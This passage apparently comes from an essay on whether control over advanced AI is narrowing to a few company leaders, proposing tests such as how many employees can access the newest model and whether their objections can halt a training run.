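- Hundreds of randomly chosen employees can use the newest system and correctly name the people who approved it.

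Wide consultation and reassuring statements from chief executives would be very weak evidence against narrowing. A company can consult thousands of people and ignore them, as Truman ignored his scientific advisers. A chief executive who says he doesn't want to control AI alone may mean it and still end up doing so.

Current evidence is also limited because companies still need their researchers. If hundreds of people can use a company's newest model today, its leaders could still either keep access open or restrict it once AI can do the research.

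A better test would track these counts as automation increases. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. If that share rose to 80% and the number of employees with access to the newest model fell from 1,000 to 30, the claim that decisions at Anthropic are narrowing would look much stronger. If several hundred employees still had access at 80%, and their objections still sometimes stopped a training run, the claim would be hard to defend.
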